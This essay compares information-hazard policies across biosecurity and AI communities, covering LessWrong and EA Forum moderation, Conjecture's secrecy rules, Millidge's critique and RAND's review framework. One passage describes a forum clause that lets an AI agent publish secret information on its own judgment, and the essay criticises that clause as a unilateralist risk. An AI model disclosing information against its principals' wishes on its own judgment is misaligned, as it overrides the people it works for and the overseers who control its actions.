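Computer security researchers routinely look for weaknesses, show that they can be exploited and publish the details. Kaufman (2023), in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, thinks this openness has been tremendously good for the field, and he understands why effective altruism's biosecurity culture might seem "potentially rotten" to someone from computer security. But he concludes that the level of caution in biosecurity is about right.

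He reasons that software flaws are easier to fix after disclosure than biological ones. A software company can usually fix a flaw within the 90 days or so that researchers allow before they publish, and users can easily protect themselves. In biology there is no company to notify, a specific fix can take years, and a general one may not exist. In terms of Bakerlee and Alexanian's example, software defenders need months to make a weakness harmless, so early disclosure adds very little exposure, but biological defenders may need decades.

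Kaufman asks readers to imagine a world full of driverless cars and robot surgeons where nobody had developed computer security, and where the few people who could cause havoc have better things to do. Introducing today's habit of publishing every flaw would go badly there, even though it works well in a world that developed with it.

Companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders against databases of dangerous sequences. In the replies on the Forum, one commenter warned that some people wanted such a database to be public. Others pointed out that access could be limited to DNA companies, or that a cryptographic system could check an order without revealing either the order or the list of hazards. Somebody objected that no device could withstand a hostile government able to take it apart. Kaufman replied that making misuse harder for individuals was still worthwhile, and more urgent.

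### A manual, a hotline and a private forum

Besides her manual and text-message hotline, Montazeri proposed a secure forum with controlled membership. She considered the Bakerlee and Alexanian guidance a good start on the manual, though she warned that not all senior people had agreed with it. Her main complaint was that it covered reading groups but not blogs, tweets, shared documents or conversations with AI models. The 2024 revision, which came after her post, is still about course discussions. Its only clause on blog posts is advice to consult somebody.

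Alexanian acknowledged that it left out many common situations. She also said that some people she respects would prefer explicit policies to the informal interventions it recommends. Others think so much talk of caution could be an attention hazard, and still others think it encourages too much secrecy.

Nobody seems to have set up a hotline by 2026. Bakerlee's form meets some of the same need, but it depends on a few people finding the time to answer. In *Biosecurity and principles-first EA field-building*, sharmaayushmaan invites keen readers to join a Slack workspace called Biosecurity Hub for its page on building the field. The workspace is the nearest thing to Montazeri's forum, but the post recommends it for organising and recruiting. Nothing in the invitation suggests that anyone vets the members for handling sensitive material, so an author shouldn't treat it as a safe place to paste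 a doubtful draft.

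## How do LessWrong, AI researchers and other institutions handle the same problem?

LessWrong shares its software and many of its members with the EA Forum. *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies*, written in March 2020 by Ben Pace, a LessWrong administrator, explains in some detail which posts he would take down. He wrote it after somebody asked him to delete a post criticising the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) early in the coronavirus pandemic, which he refused to do.

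Pace believed that people working on catastrophic biological risks agreed on suppressing two kinds of information: even rough designs for pathogens that could kill millions of people, and weaknesses that adversaries could exploit now. He knew of no consensus on any other kind.

If somebody posted their best guess at how to build such a pathogen, Pace would first move the post back to the author's drafts. He would then talk to the author, urge them to think carefully and introduce them to people who had studied the problem. He expected some authors to have reasonable objections, but if an author seemed indifferent to the possible damage, he would remove the post permanently. Pace knew the author could publish elsewhere, but LessWrong ranks well in search engines and he didn't want the material to be easy to find.

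He describes the agreed category as designs that could kill millions, but he says he would remove posts about pathogens that could kill at least 1% of the world's population, about 78 million people in 2020. He doesn't say what he would do about a design that might kill fifty thousand, though he would probably remove that too.

### The CDC dispute

The post that Pace declined to delete, *Credibility of the CDC on SARS-CoV-2*, listed official advice and decisions that its two authors considered misleading. They complained, for example, that the CDC had reported no community spread while testing only people who had been to China or met a confirmed case, and that it had discouraged healthy people from wearing masks. They guessed that the agency wanted to save masks for health workers, and accepted that this might have been the best use of them. If they guessed right, the CDC had itself treated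 the usefulness of masks as an information hazard.

Pace thought the criticism would help readers decide how far to trust official advice, and that a crisis was the best time to press for improvements before a worse pandemic. He also distrusted any request to protect a powerful institution from honest criticism. The worst outcome he could imagine was that the post would spread widely, the public would lose faith in the CDC, and people would later die because they only partly followed a quarantine. He considered this severe but not existential, and thought only an existential risk could override the case for open discussion.

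This is a very high bar, and Bostrom's definition of an information hazard has no such limit. Taken literally, the bar would require LessWrong to leave up a true post that got a hundred thousand people killed. Pace wavered on a milder case, advice on how to escape a mass quarantine. He first wrote that he could imagine removing it, then added a note that he was no longer sure, because people often give such advice out of distrust of their government.

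David Manheim, the post's main critic, replied that Pace had answered the wrong argument. Manheim had asked LessWrong to hold itself to higher standards and hadn't claimed that the post could cause an existential crisis. He agreed that people should discuss government failures, but thought it far worse to tell readers who knew nothing about the disease that they would be better off ignoring the CDC. He also said that the authors had left most of the post's factual errors and unreasonable criticisms uncorrected. This complaint has some merit, because one heading in the post now attributes a ban on outside testing to other parts of the government, but the ban is still on the list of the CDC's failings.

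Information hazards are true by definition, so errors are a separate problem. Pace blurred this distinction by counting an argument with a false conclusion as an infohazard. Another commenter, Vaniver, understood Manheim to mean that the criticisms were true but would do more harm than good. Manheim later conceded that he had used the term too loosely, and regretted not focusing on the errors. The distinction matters to moderators, who can ask an author to correct a false claim but can only limit who sees a true and harmful one.

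As a compromise, somebody suggested showing the post only to logged-in users, so that it couldn't spread among readers with less context. Manheim said this would remove about 95% of his concern, but LessWrong didn't have the feature.

A co-author later reviewed the post's eight main claims and found that the five about past events had not been overturned, that the post had been right about masks and the CDC right about packages, and that the eighth claim was too ambiguous to judge. Deleting the post would therefore have removed some good advice. But counting correct claims can't settle Manheim's worry, which was partly that readers might stop listening to the CDC when it was right.

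### LessWrong's rules beside the Forum's

Pace was describing how he would use his powers, and LessWrong doesn't seem to have turned his account into a formal rule. As of September 2026, the moderation section of LessWrong's FAQ doesn't mention information hazards. It limits removal to "extremely extreme and exceedingly severe cases", in which the team will probably return the material to the author's drafts. LessWrong's topic page *Information Hazards* defines the term and includes a warning that excessive controls on information have dangers of their own. The page is for discussing the concept, not for posting actual hazards.

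| | EA Forum | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | None in the norms guide | On the topic page: true information that could harm people or other sentient beings |
| Threshold | The hazard must "concern us" | Only the most extreme cases; Pace's example is a pathogen able to kill 1% of humanity |
| Procedure | Delete the post or edit out a passage, tell the author, discuss a revision; appeals go through a form | Return the post to drafts; Pace would also talk to the author and suggest experts; complaints about the team go to Vaniver |
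| Openness | No routine announcement of removals | Moderators usually publish their reasoning |

LessWrong's moderators describe their approach as a kind of case law. They decide each situation as it comes up and write down their reasons, which users can treat as precedents. This works well for disputes about civility, but a precedent on hazardous information would be hard to publish without repeating part of the hazard. Pace's essay is the closest LessWrong has to such a precedent, and it is about a post he left up.

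According to LessWrong's guide for new users, moderators review every first post before it goes live. They put rejected posts on a public page, without the username, so that people can check the moderators' decisions. This openness is admirable for ordinary rejected posts, but it would be dangerous if one contained a pathogen design. The guide makes no exception for hazardous posts, though moderators would presumably move them to drafts instead.

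The EA Forum warns authors that it may remove hazardous information, while LessWrong's FAQ doesn't indicate that its moderators consider the subject at all. But LessWrong's language about extreme cases gives authors a better idea of how rarely to expect a removal.

### Why AI is harder than biology

Neither forum has anything like Pace's two categories for AI. The nearest equivalent to a pathogen design would be a discovery that makes AI systems much more powerful, but safety work can produce such discoveries too. A researcher who works out why a neural network learns some things badly may help others correct its faults, but also help them train a stronger one sooner. Biosecurity authors can often avoid the dangerous part by writing about broad defences, whereas in AI the same finding may be both useful and dangerous.

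The harm is also more diffuse. A single training trick is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it might be one of hundreds that each bring dangerous systems a little closer. A contribution like that is hard to compare with a threshold such as 1% of humanity. The author may not know whether the trick works on large systems, because testing it would take more computing power than they have.

Secrecy also hinders AI safety research, because researchers depend on other people to find the flaws in their ideas. Some think secrecy is still worthwhile. One author on the EA Forum urged people to stop posting AI research, arguing that each person who holds back reduces the danger slightly even if everyone else keeps posting. This might be true of findings that mainly help capabilities research, but as general advice it would also suppress work meant to make AI safe.

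People in the field have asked for a more precise policy. LessWrong's topic page lists Vanessa Kosoy's *Needed: AI infohazard policy*, from September 2020. In a November 2022 question that received two comments, Roman Leventov asked what the best current infohazard policy was for research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

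### Conjecture's policy

Conjecture, an AI safety company, expected some of its own research to produce capability advances. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) set out rules for its staff, interns and collaborators. The company published the rules so that outsiders could hold it to them, and so that other organisations could adopt something similar and share secrets with more confidence.

Conjecture's policy covers only information that could speed up progress towards AGI, so an embarrassing fact about the company doesn't count. Its examples include sharing code or techniques that train networks faster, and telling outsiders that the company is using, or is merely interested in, a published training method. Since that method is already public, the second restriction guards against attention hazards.

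Conjecture labels every project secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, and only particular groups, such as Conjecture and one other laboratory, may know about a private one. A written list records who has access and which details they may share more widely. Conjecture labels whole projects rather than single ideas because people find it easier to keep track of a few large secrets than many small ones. It counts the EA Forum and LessWrong as public, and warns staff that they can't take back anything they post there.

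Conjecture justified the short lists with some arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is

$$0.99^{30} \approx 0.74.$$

At 95% each, it falls to 21%, and at 90%, to 4%. This is the unilateralist's curse calculation, applied to leaks instead of decisions to publish.

An "infohazard coordinator", initially the company's head, Connor Leahy, knows about every secret and private project. Anyone can ask him to make a new project secret, and he has to justify a refusal. Releasing information is much harder. A secret project becomes private only if the coordinator and all its members agree. A private project becomes public only if all its members agree again and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve.

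Requiring unanimity prevents one careless optimist from releasing something harmful, but it also lets one excessive pessimist block a harmless release. Suppose a project has ten members, each with a 4% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless release. If their errors are independent, somebody will object about a third of the time, since $1 - 0.96^{10} \approx 0.34$. The company would then lose the benefit of discussing that work openly. It took this benefit seriously, estimating in its notes that 99% of ideas aren't solutions and are valuable only because they help other people think.

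Conjecture promises to immediately dismiss anyone who deliberately leaks information, including senior leaders, but to be lenient about honest mistakes. Staff who are keeping a secret should admit it when asked directly, and explain why. The EA Forum couldn't copy most of this policy, because its authors don't sign nondisclosure agreements and its moderators usually don't see a post until it is finished. But an author could decide who may know about a project before starting it, as Conjecture does. Conjecture published the policy when the policy was still new, so the post has no evidence of how well it worked.

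### Does the label stop useful work?

Beren Millidge, a researcher who had worked at Conjecture, came to think that people in this community called far too many ideas infohazardous, and that this got in the way of useful research. His essay reached LessWrong in December 2023. He proposed that people should apply the label only when they have strong evidence for four things:

- the idea improves capabilities by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference;
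- it works on real systems at scale;
- the field doesn't already know about it;
- there is no reason to think it helps safety more than capabilities.

These conditions would address a common kind of vanity, in which somebody treats an untested idea as too dangerous to share and so never hears that it is wrong. But almost no independent researcher could meet the conditions, because few can test an idea at scale, and gathering evidence might involve telling the people who would misuse the idea.

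A LessWrong commenter focused on who is speaking and to whom. A stranger who announces the next great breakthrough in AI poses little danger even if they are right, because strangers do this constantly and nobody listens. The same claim could matter a great deal in a keynote speech, or if it came with working code. For a Forum author, this means that a clear explanation or a ready-to-run program may be more hazardous than the bare idea.

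The reply's author also rejected the requirement that an idea work at scale. Early rockets would have looked useless beside good aeroplanes, and for a long time wouldn't have flown at all, but each new component would have been progress towards a rocket. The author similarly worried that obscure research on how the brain works might supply one piece of a recipe for powerful AI without producing anything impressive.

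The most practical suggestion was to ask whether capabilities researchers will probably discover and publish the idea anyway before AI becomes transformative. If so, a safety researcher can often keep quiet and work on something else until it is published. The delay does little harm if the researcher has other valuable work to do, and none if the idea was wrong. This seems a better test than Millidge's for a single doubtful result. It is less helpful to someone whose whole research programme depends on the result, because they may wait years without anyone publishing it.

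### What the forums now say about AI

The forums' recent AI rules are mostly about whether a person or an AI wrote a post. Under version 2 of its policy on AI-written text, from 3 July 2026, the EA Forum (2026) runs posts through a detector called Pangram and labels them by how much AI-written text the detector finds. The policy doesn't restrict information about building more powerful AI.

The detector does matter to anyone with a sensitive draft, though, because it runs automatically a few seconds after the draft is saved. Another system has therefore processed the text before the author decides whether to publish. If a draft might contain a hazard, it is safer to write it elsewhere.

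LessWrong's policy on AI agents (systems that act with some independence) has a clause that leans towards disclosure. Under the 2025 policy, an agent may normally post only with a human who has put real work into the text and vouches for it. However, an agent may post alone if it has little-known information and believes, after careful thought, that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects, "even if someone would prefer that it be kept secret". The moderators kept this clause when they updated the policy in 2026.

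The clause could let an AI system expose serious wrongdoing by its developer, but it also leaves the decision to a single agent, which is the situation that produces the unilateralist's curse. LessWrong tells an agent that is unsure to contact a moderator, and says the exception is more likely to apply if no other copies of the agent exist. The second condition would help somewhat, since each additional copy is another chance to misjudge the same secret. But an agent that is confidently wrong, like a human author in the same position, wouldn't think it needed to ask a moderator.

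### Formal review at RAND

RAND, an American research organisation, has a much more formal procedure for its biosecurity work. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra et al., 2025) describes a review that starts before a project does. It defines an "information hazard of concern" as information that somebody could misuse, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat with broad consequences for health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The EA Forum's moderators could adopt most of this definition without changing the five words they use now.

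The review has two forms. The first usually takes less than half an hour, and researchers complete it while writing a proposal. If they answer that the project won't produce information hazards and their managers agree, they can skip the other questions about risk. The second form takes about an hour. Researchers fill it in within eight weeks of starting the project and no later than its midpoint, when they should know more about what they are likely to find. They repeat both forms at the end, before publication, to catch anything unexpected.

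Atanda and colleagues ask researchers to score likelihood from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain), and impact from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The averaged scores, after an adjustment, place the project on a five-by-five grid divided into four categories: no risk, some risk, major risk and critical risk. A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for impact is rated "some risk". RAND would let it proceed but publish the results without the methods or sensitive data. In the most extreme cases, managers may stop the research.

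The grid is least reliable for the most severe risks. Atanda and colleagues warn that it can give a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance the same likelihood rating. For an event that would kill a million people, those chances mean 100 and 10,000 expected deaths, yet both projects would get the same score. They advise managers to judge unlikely but severe events separately and to estimate the expected harm directly where possible.

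Managers can call in a panel of internal and outside experts for difficult cases, but they make the final decision, so RAND still regulates itself. The alternative in the United States has been government review, but the country's own biosecurity advisory board admitted that this had covered only a small fraction of the relevant research. Atanda and colleagues also report a proposal for an independent authority that would give scientists routine advice and let them report mistakes without punishment. Conjecture's leniency towards honest mistakes is also meant to encourage reporting, since people who expect to lose their jobs will probably hide a leak until it is too late to contain.

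Few people would answer 26 questions before publishing a blog post, but the Forum could follow the same order, asking everyone one quick question and then reviewing at length the few posts that need it. RAND's option of publishing results without methods would also suit many biology posts. It would help less with an AI post whose main contribution is the method.
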